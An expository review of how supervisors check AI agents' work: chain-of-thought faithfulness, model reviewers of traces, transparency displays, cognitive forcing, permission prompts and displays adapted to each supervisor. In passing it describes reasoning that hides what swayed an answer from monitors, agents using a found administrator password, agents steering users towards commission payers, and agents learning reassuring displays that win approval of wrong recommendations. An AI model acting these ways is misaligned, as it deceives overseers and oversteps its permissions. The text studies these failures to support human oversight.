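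Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. Later edits are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because developers also miss errors and change code that works. An agent may have good reason to change course after reading the code, so an alert for every abandoned step would probably waste the supervisor's time.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

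A log can show that an agent opened a particular website but not why it chose that one. A supervisor usually has only the model's stated reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, to explain the choice. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the request affects the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. If information affects the answer without passing through the written reasoning, a supervisor reading it can't see that influence.

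Researchers commonly plant a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer. Suppose a model recommends releasing an inmate, but switches to recommending refusal when researchers add a note to the file saying that the parole board expects a refusal. If the model's reasoning covers the man's offences but not the note, it omits what changed the answer. An examiner could find nothing wrong with the reasoning and still not know that the note mattered.

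Measurements of how faithfully models report their reasoning vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The results also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about how sensitive they are to the classifier that evaluates the reasoning.

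Other tests alter the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model probably didn't depend on that step. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that a supervisor could also use, which is to change the factors that were decisive according to the reasoning and run the model again. An examiner can test a counterfactual explanation in a similar way.

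Hint experiments may make stated reasoning look less faithful than it is on difficult work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. A hint lets the model answer without doing the work, so the written steps are less necessary. The paper also mentions evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer, so a long argument may contain little that affected the result.

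Training can also make reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites experiments in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

For the aquarium question, a statement in the reasoning that the agent guessed the child's price would be enough, and a supervisor doesn't need a complete account of the model's computation. If the reasoning doesn't mention a guess, the agent may still have made one, so the supervisor should look for the price in the screenshots.

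### When another model reviews the trace

A supervisor with too many traces to read may ask a second language model to check them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a different paper from the one on AI confidence with the same main title. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in each of those cases, the customer reviews given to the models included one that revealed the problem.

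The researchers wrote the traces from templates, so they could add detail without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Some recommendations came with no trace, some with a four-step summary, and some with a check of each requirement. The most detailed trace also included a statement that the agent had verified one requirement again. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke this requirement, so the statement was false.

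Despite the false claims, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But more detail made them reject more correct work. When the customer reviews didn't state which restaurant they described, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most detailed trace. The added detail made the models more inclined to reject work, but hardly changed how well they could tell correct work from incorrect work.

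The models behind this average differed widely. Wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The three models with the clearest increases all had open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The experiment tested only five models, so it can't show whether open weights were the reason.

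Some of the rejections were understandable, because a reviewer can't confirm a claim about a restaurant's prices without knowing which reviews are about that restaurant. Labelling the reviews reduced Qwen3-Next's wrongful rejections with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%, but the rate still rose with the trace's detail, from 25% with no trace. Even with labels, models often rejected a recommendation as wrong because no review confirmed that it met a requirement, and a longer trace contained more claims to confirm.

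The people in the Microsoft study tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. But the two experiments don't allow a direct comparison of people and models, because no people reviewed the restaurant recommendations and the models were given the decisive evidence. A reviewing model might also miss a guessed ticket price if the real price appeared nowhere in the trace.

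Wrongful rejections become a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose an agent is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewing model catches all 100 errors but also rejects 60% of the correct answers. The reviewer rejects 640 answers, 540 of them correct. The supervisor can safely accept the other 360, but must check the 640 or lose the 540 correct ones. The reviewer's confidence may not show which rejections are wrong. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

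## The agent's purpose and the expected consequences

An agent can carry out every step correctly, report its work accurately and still recommend something the supervisor should reject. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to cut the cost of running a website, and it recommends switching off the backup servers. Its estimate of the saving may be exact, but the engineer also wanted the website to survive a breakdown, and the agent aimed only to cut the cost.

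An agent may also serve somebody other than its user. A travel program that earns commission from certain hotels can have better data than its users and still steer them to the wrong hotel. Or an agent may exceed its authority, for example by repairing a fault with an administrator's password that it found in a file. The repair may work, but nobody gave the agent permission to use that account.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations helps to separate these problems from incompetence. It bases trustworthiness on *ability* (skill at the task), *benevolence* (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit) and *integrity* (keeping to principles that this person accepts). The hotel commission is a problem of benevolence, and the password is a problem of integrity. The website agent is harder to classify because everyone involved may have meant well.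 Its fault lies in what Lee and See call purpose. The model was meant for people, and software may not wish anybody well, so an agent's benevolence depends mostly on who built it, who pays for it and what they designed it to achieve.

An agent's overall success rate can hide the effect of a conflict of interest. Suppose a company's purchasing program recommends suppliers for 100 purchases. In 80 of them, no supplier pays the program's developer a commission, and the program picks the best offer 76 times. In the other 20, one supplier does pay a commission, and the program picks the best offer only 8 times. The program's success rate is 84% overall, but 95% when no supplier pays and 40% when one does. A manager who knows which suppliers pay can accept the 80 recommendations made without a commission and compare the offers personally in the other 20.

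Knowing about the commission helps the supervisor decide which recommendations to accept or reject, whereas a general statement such as "this program finds the best offer" does not, because it would accompany all 100 recommendations.

### Checking claims about purpose

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes Lyons's 2013 proposal for what a robot should communicate. Its "intentional model" covers why the designers built the robot and how the robot pursues that purpose. For example, if the robot can override a human instruction, the operator should know when and why it might do so. A "teamwork model" covers who is responsible for each task.

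A supervisor can compare an agent's behaviour with its stated intention, but the statement alone is weak evidence of the agent's purpose. A purchasing program that favours suppliers who pay to be recommended could display the same statement as an impartial program.

Some agents store their goals in a form that people can inspect. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that keep their beliefs about the world, goals and chosen plans as separate items. When asked about an action, such a program can look up the items behind it in a log. It might report that it deleted a folder because it believed the folder was a duplicate, or because its goal was to free disk space. The supervisor can check the belief by comparing the two folders, and the reported goal is one the program actually used. A language model's stated goal, by contrast, may be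 no more faithful than the rest of its stated reasoning.

Other facts about purpose have to come from people. Developers know what they designed and tested the system for, and contracts show who pays them. The supervisor's organisation decides what the agent may do, and can enforce this by withholding passwords or blocking commands. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent may use an administrator's account should ask the person responsible for the account.

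Narrow commitments are easier to check than broad ones. A supervisor can tell from a log that an agent broke a commitment to delete only files older than 90 days, but can't confirm from any log that it acts in the user's best interests.

### Goals, reasons and projections

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out a model of what an agent should show its operator. The model is based on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what these mean together and predict what will happen next. It has three corresponding levels, illustrated here with an invented request to delete some files.

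| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed action | Delete logs older than 90 days to make room for tonight's backup |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The disk is 96% full, and nobody has opened these logs this year |
| 3 | Predicted consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | The backup will probably fit, but auditors may need the logs |

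An engineer who knows that an audit starts on Monday can reject this request immediately. Level 2 shows that the agent judged the logs by how recently anyone had opened them, and level 3 gives the fact that matters to the engineer's decision.

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome rather than all three levels, though Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Chen and colleagues also don't expect more information to increase trust in every case, since trust should fall if the information reveals that the agent is unreliable.

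Their list of possible outcomes includes one that most scores for accepting and rejecting leave out, in which the operator overrides a wrong recommendation but substitutes another wrong action. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, but it can when there are many alternatives. For example, an engineer who rejects a recommendation to delete the logs and instead deletes the only copy of the customer records was right to reject it, but is worse off than if they had accepted it.

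### Accepting and rejecting plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels with people playing the operator of several unmanned military vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. Participants received messages with intelligence reports and the commander's intentions, then chose a plan. Everyone completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

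At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, with text and a chart of factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The top level also showed uncertainty about the projections. Uncertain items appeared transparent on the screen, and the text included statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara reports the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection at the middle and top levels, and how much they changed from the lowest level. The last two columns below follow from those rates.

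| What operators saw | Accepted right plans | Rejected wrong plans | All decisions right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.10 |

Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of missions. The agent's reasons helped participants accept more right plans and reject more wrong ones. Few explanations in other experiments did both. When the agent also gave its uncertainty, participants rejected 14 percentage points more of the wrong plans, but the 2-point rise in correct acceptance was not significant. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase.

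The benefit probably depended on what the operators knew. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints. An operator with an intelligence report may know that one of them doesn't matter, but can't tell that the constraint has distorted the plan unless the agent shows its reasoning. The parole examiner who knows about a job offer is in a similar position.

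The conditions favoured a good result because the researchers supplied the outside information that exposed the errors, and everything the agent displayed in support of its plans was accurate. The participants were students, and each saw only three wrong plans at each level, so one decision changed a person's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The top level presented projections and their uncertainty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

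Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more at the top level than at the lowest, although it was wrong equally often at both. They were also much better at rejecting its wrong plans at the top level. The 2018 paper suggests that displaying uncertainty can build trust in an agent's ability to recognise its limits. If so, a higher trust rating does not necessarily mean over-reliance.

Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment that added projections and uncertainty separately. People again performed best when the screen showed everything, but this time they took longer to decide. An early report of these results omitted the statistics needed to tell whether the differences in accuracy were significant.

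Predictions were less helpful in an experiment by Wright and colleagues, described by Bhaskara, in which people chose routes for a squad of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw a chart of how each route would affect total resource use consumed more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. There was no such difference in battery use.

Wright and colleagues also had people guide a convoy with an agent's help. When the agent gave a reason for changing route, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. The benefit disappeared when the agent also said the fog report was an hour old, perhaps because people found it hard to know what its age implied. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the agent's reasons helped little and seemed to hurt the performance of people prone to complacency.

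Another study used a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. People were better at answering questions about its reasoning and future state when they saw its predictions than when they saw only its reasons. Showing them its uncertainty as well did not improve their answers further. The participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's decisions, so it is unclear whether understanding it better would have helped them do so.

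User ratings can also reflect more than the information provided. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2023), 21 older adults exercised with two versions of a robot and rated the version that gave predicted outcomes as more useful. But that version also adjusted the exercises to each person's performance, so they may have preferred the better training.

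### Agreement with the supervisor's values

An agent can appeal to a supervisor's values as well as to a goal. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation.

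For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

The researchers asked participants which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, participants picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice, in 31% the one that matched both their values and their choice, and in 29% the one that matched only their choice. The researchers suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it rests on values they hold. However, they inferred each participant's favoured choice from the questionnaire, so participants may sometimes have preferred the "opposite"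 choice. For example, someone who cares a great deal about friends may still want to stay at home.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 write replies arguing for each choice from each value, and independent readers could usually identify the choice and the value in each reply. A language model can therefore use a supervisor's own values to support either recommendation. Shared values may make advice more appealing, but they don't show that it is right. The experiment couldn't test whether people followed better advice, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answers.

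Participants then imagined using the same three advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology, and no longer clearly preferred any of them. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them to edit, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The 12% and 38% figures are the fairest comparison because they come from the same six tasks.

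These choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The researchers suggest that willingness to delegate may depend on whether people can review or correct what the agent does, but they did not test this.

### Stakes and reversibility

Being able to undo a wrong action lowers the acceptance threshold, A / (A + R), because the cost of wrongly accepting becomes

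A = v × U + (1 − v) × L.

L is the full loss if the mistake stands, U is the cost of undoing it, and v is the chance that someone notices the mistake and undoes it in time.

Suppose we rate the harm of losing the audit logs at 1,000, of having to restore them from a backup at 20, and of wrongly refusing to delete them at 10.

| Situation | Cost of wrongly accepting | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
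| No backup | 1,000 | 99% |
| Backup, and half of mistakes undone in time | 510 | 98% |
| Backup, and 90% of mistakes undone in time | 118 | 92% |
| Backup, and every mistake undone in time | 20 | 67% |

A backup helps little if it will probably expire before anyone notices the missing logs. An engineer who is 95% sure the deletion is right should refuse it in the first two situations and accept it in the last two. Having someone check the files the next morning could therefore help more than another page of reasons from the agent.

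Refusals can be reversible too. If the engineer can approve the deletion tomorrow with almost no harm from the delay, the harm of wrongly refusing today might fall from 10 to 1. If 90% of mistakes are undone in time, the confidence required rises from 92% to 99%, so waiting is better. In parole, a board can reconsider a refusal at a later hearing, but it can't give the inmate back the time spent in prison.

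The agent can supply some of the facts for this calculation, such as which files it would delete and where the backups are. But its account of the consequences may contain the same mistake as its recommendation. An agent that wrongly classifies the logs as duplicates will also predict that deleting them does no harm. The engineer needs to check with the auditors whether they need the logs and have someone test that the backup restores them. The company has to decide how serious the loss would be.

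No level of confidence that an action is harmless can replace permission to take it. If the logs belong to another department, a 99.9% chance that deleting them is harmless doesn't entitle the agent to delete them or the engineer to approve the deletion.

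## Form, timing and interaction

The effect of information depends on its content, its form, when it arrives and how much else the supervisor has to read. A warning that auditors need the logs doesn't help if the engineer reads it after approving the deletion, or never reaches the line that contains it.

### One message in four forms

An agent could present an 80% chance that its recommendation is right as "80% likely to be right", "right in 8 of 10 similar cases", "probably right" or a drawing of ten figures with eight shaded.

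A percentage is ambiguous unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. An engineer could similarly take an agent's "80%" to mean that four-fifths of a proposed change is correct.

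"Right in 8 of 10 similar cases" removes that ambiguity. Counts are also easier to combine. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a supervisor might read that the agent is wrong in 43% of disagreements and that the warning light comes on for 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Few people could work out from this how likely the agent is to be wrong when the light is on. The same information in counts is that the light comes on in 16 disagreements and the agent is wrong in 12 of them. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave doctors similar problems about medical tests. The doctors got 10% right with percentages and 46% with counts.

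Words are the least precise of the four. A supervisor who needs to be 67% sure can't tell whether "probably right" is enough. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that readers took the panel's terms to mean something closer to 50%. Adding the numbers beside the words reduced this gap.

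A picture of ten figures with eight shaded makes 80% easy to grasp, but ten figures can't show the difference between 99% and 99.9%. There is little evidence on how well graphics work for supervisors in particular. The operators of unmanned vehicles who did best saw transparent icons and written statements of uncertainty together, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

### Before, with or after the recommendation

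A supervisor can learn an agent's track record and known limits in advance, because they don't change from case to case. The agent's confidence in a recommendation should appear alongside that recommendation. An explanation that arrives after the recommendation may only strengthen a decision the supervisor has already made.

A designer can also hold back the recommendation until the supervisor has decided alone, so that the supervisor's first answer is separate evidence. In the example, agreement raises the chance that the agent is right from 80% to 92% only because neither has seen the other's answer. Supervisors who see the agent's answer first may shift towards it, and their agreement is then weaker evidence. But deciding first takes time in every case, and when an agent has worked for an hour, the supervisor could have to redo the whole job.

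In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without its confidence level. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs meant to make people think: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

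| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and they did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with a forcing design. So people followed the AI less in general, but the drop was larger for wrong suggestions, which is a modest sign that they got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding before seeing the suggestion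 works better than having to wait for it.

It is less clear that users dislike the forcing designs than summaries of the experiment suggest. Participants rated these designs as significantly more complex than immediate suggestions, but average ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who chooses the version users like best could therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

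Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort. This holds for the full answer, which includes both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full answer from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

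Later tests have given mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting text. Showing only part of the explanation, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

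The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who looks again at a picture of a meal may notice the rice that the AI missed, but thinking for another 30 seconds about whether a patient will become violent provides no new evidence.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to people's review of language model output. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither.

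People who considered assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. The paper's adjusted analysis ranks the four groups by accuracy in the reverse order, with the assumptions group last. Perhaps the analysis counted errors as successes. If so, questions about assumptions would have a clear advantage over no questions, but the published results don't establish one. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

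*When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) advises caution about "small nudge, big effect" claims. Even an effective design needs users who will put up with it. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a commentator named Riva suggests that doctors and judges may accept the extra effort, but that people doing routine tasks usually abandon systems that require it.

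### Asking questions and changing inputs

An interactive agent lets the supervisor choose what to look into. The parole examiner could correct the number of prior offences and run the program again, ask the agent where it found a figure, or open the page it relied on.

Trying different inputs helps an examiner judge a recommendation when the result could differ depending on whether the recommendation is right. For example, if a clerk confirms that one of an inmate's four recorded offences is a duplicate, the examiner can change the number to three and see whether the recommendation changes. If the examiner instead tries values just to see how the program behaves, the score will rise with more offences and fall with age, as it should. But it would do this for every inmate, including those the program gets wrong, so the examiner feels more certain without having learned anything about this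 one.

Freedom to explore also lets people stop when they get an answer they like. If each answer has a 20% chance of appearing to support the examiner's first impression, whether or not that impression is correct, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five answers will. This may partly explain why people who questioned ChatGPT in an earlier experiment usually kept their answers and often became more confident.

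Hiding details until the supervisor opens them keeps the screen short, but the supervisor has to know when to look. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. If the agent guessed a ticket price, for example, that should therefore appear beside the answer, while the screenshots can stay behind a link.

Supervisors can also question an agent's work while it is in progress. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but they mostly found its trace hard to follow. One said, "I basically trust it." The researchers then built Sidecar, a second assistant that reads the agent's work in progress, lists decisions the agent has made without asking, and answers questions without interfering.

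Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to build a web application and generate a video. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task and noticed choices they had forgotten to specify. Bringing up such choices is a good use of interaction, because only the user can say whether they are right. But the participants' perceived mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps far in the future were especially tiring.

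### How much to show

The two convoy experiments mentioned earlier show that one extra detail can undo the benefit of another. In each experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, an agent recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the errors, for instance that a hazard had cleared.

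One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw the agent's reasons, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reasons and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and the agent's reasons were longer and included how it had weighed each hazard.

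| What the agent gave | Wrong recommendations accepted, first experiment (of 6) | Second experiment (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Reasons | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Reasons and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving reasons for recommendations cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information reversed most of that reduction. Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ambiguity of a report's age. Overload is less likely, since participants' overall workload ratings did not rise significantly. It might be more useful to tell supervisors how often reports of that age turn out to be wrong.

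Participants in the first experiment rated the agent lowest for trust and usability when it gave reasons without saying how old those reasons were. They also caught the most errors in that condition.

In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong recommendations they accepted. People who could see both routes accepted only about one of the six wrong recommendations even without reasons, so reasons had few errors left to prevent. But these participants also rejected between three and four of the 12 right recommendations. In every group, including with the longer reasons, they made about 13 right decisions out of 18, only one more than they would have made by accepting everything.

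Evidence is mixed on whether more information increases workload. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reports that some studies found an increase, some found no effect, and some found a decrease because people got facts they needed. The effect probably depends on how much of the message is relevant to the decision.

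Sanneman and colleagues express the trade-off with a method called the information bottleneck, which looks for the summary that maximises

informativeness − β × complexity.

Informativeness is how many bits the summary carries about what the reader needs to predict. Complexity is how many bits it carries about the original details, and β is the penalty on each of those bits.

Suppose an agent makes four equally common kinds of request: to read a file, run a test, delete a folder or send an email. The supervisor needs to know only whether the action is reversible, and the first two are. Naming the exact action takes 2 bits, of which 1 is useful, while labelling it "reversible" or "irreversible" supplies the same useful bit using only 1. With β at 0.5, the label is better, scoring 0.5 against 0 for the exact name.

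In experiments with two simple games, Sanneman and colleagues found that people's workload was higher when summaries of an agent's goals were more complex, and their understanding was better when the summaries were more accurate. One of the two measures of understanding showed the link with accuracy in only one game, where the summaries were easier to read. Summarizing also depends on someone correctly judging what the reader needs. For example, a supervisor who sees only the label "irreversible" on a proposal to delete a folder cannot tell whether it contains temporary files or the audit logs.

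### Hundreds of requests for permission

Coding agents often ask before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The rate alone doesn't establish that people are clicking without reading, though it suggests they may be.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 930 are acceptable. A perfectly attentive user approves those 930 and refuses the other 70. A user who ignores the requests' content and approves 93% at random also approves about 930, but about 65 of these should have been refused. To tell the two users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad, or include some test requests that an attentive user would refuse but that do no harm if approved.

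Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. They may also have been giving the agent harder jobs. The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they stopped the right actions.

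Reading every request carefully may not be worth the time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all to find it takes more than eight hours. It is better for the agent to ask less often. In *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and network addresses, cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, 160 of the 1,000 requests would remain and would take 80 minutes to read, but this helps only if the harmful request is among them.

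### Adapting to the supervisor

An agent could instead tailor its messages to the supervisor, for example by adding evidence for someone who accepts everything or shortening messages for someone who is overloaded. To do so, it has to estimate the supervisor's trust and workload without stopping to ask.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues built such a system for a simulated search of buildings (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020). A robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside, so it saved time on average only when the chance of gunmen was below 20%. The robot could give its recommendation with one of three amounts of supporting information.

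Akash and colleagues model trust and workload as hidden conditions that are each either low or high. Their model infers trust from whether people follow the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond. It also estimates how each condition changes with the robot's latest recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and how much information the robot displayed. The system then picks the display that should lead to the best results. They report that adjusting the display this way can optimise the joint performance of person and robot.

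As an invented example, suppose people follow 95% of recommendations when their trust is high and 50% when it is low, and the system initially treats the two levels as equally likely. Its estimated probability of high trust rises to 66% if the person follows a recommendation and falls to 9% if they reject it. But the person may have rejected the recommendation because it was wrong. The model assumes that the chance of following a recommendation depends only on trust, so it can't tell from a single rejection whether the supervisor caught an error or distrusts the robot. Slow responses are also ambiguous, since they can come from overload or careful checking.

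The system's objective matters even more. Akash and colleagues optimised for task performance, which they could measure because they knew where the gunmen were. Outside a laboratory, developers often lack data on outcomes but always have a record of approvals, so they may be tempted to maximise approval instead.

Suppose an agent's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and it can present them in either of two displays. With a reassuring display, supervisors accept 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. With a display that lists doubts, they accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Supervisors therefore approve more recommendations with the reassuring display (94% compared with 78%) but make fewer correct decisions (78% compared with 86%). An agent that learns from approvals will settle on the reassuring display, even if nobody intended it to manipulate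 anyone.

Maximising reported trust would be no safer, since the convoy operators rated the agent lowest when they caught the most errors. A developer can limit the risk by testing each display on cases with known answers, and by requiring it to show certain items, such as irreversible actions and guessed figures, so that the agent can't learn to leave them out.

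## Taxonomies for comparing human-agent systems

Developers and researchers need common names for the kinds of information an agent gives its supervisor. A developer might require every display to show which figures the agent guessed and which actions cannot be undone. A researcher might want to know whether a parole program and an aircraft's icing monitor give their supervisors the same kind of help. But papers on automation, robots and machine learning often use different names for similar information, or one name for several kinds of information.

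### The 2022 taxonomy

Cancro and colleagues wrote their survey partly to supply a common vocabulary. They searched Google Scholar for "trust", "trust calibration" and "calibrate trust", read papers on automation, explainable AI, decision aids and robots, and followed the references to find more. They included only papers in which one person supervises one agent and judges its individual outputs. They sorted the supporting information in these papers along four dimensions. The parole examples below are invented.

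| Dimension | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Case-based | Past examples relevant to this case | "The most similar past inmate reoffended" |
| Content | Sensitivity | How much the inputs would have to change to alter the output | "With three prior offences, the recommendation would be release" |
| Content | Influence | How much each input affected the output | "Prior offences counted most" |
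| Content | Confidence or risk | The estimated chance that the output is right or that an event will happen | "80% likely to be right" |
| Content | Historic performance | Success statistics from relevant past cases | "Right in 160 of 200 property cases" |
| Content | Uncertainty | An estimate of what the agent doesn't know | "This inmate is unlike anyone in the training data" |
| Content | Logic rationale | The reasoning that led to the output | "Refuse, because his offences are recent" |
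| Modality | Narrative | Text | A sentence |
| Modality | Values | Numbers | "70%" or "2 out of 3" |
| Modality | Graphical | Pictures | A bar chart or highlighting |
| Interactivity | Yes or no | Whether the supervisor can explore by changing inputs or settings | A form for rerunning the program |
| Timing | Proactive | Before the agent does the task | A plan |
| Timing | Concurrent | With the recommendation | A percentage beside it |
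| Timing | Post-hoc | After the result, on request or when something unusual happens | An answer to "why did you do that?" |

A full code takes one category from each dimension. For example, a percentage printed beside a recommendation has the code "confidence or risk", "values", "not interactive", "concurrent". There are 7 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 126 possible codes. Most real displays need several codes because they contain several kinds of information.

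Separating content from modality is useful because experimenters often change both at once. Zhang and colleagues presented the model's confidence as a sentence and its explanation as a bar chart. Confidence affected when people switched to the model's answer and the explanation didn't, but the comparison can't show how much of that difference came from the chart. Coding content and modality separately lets a reader spot this problem before comparing the results.

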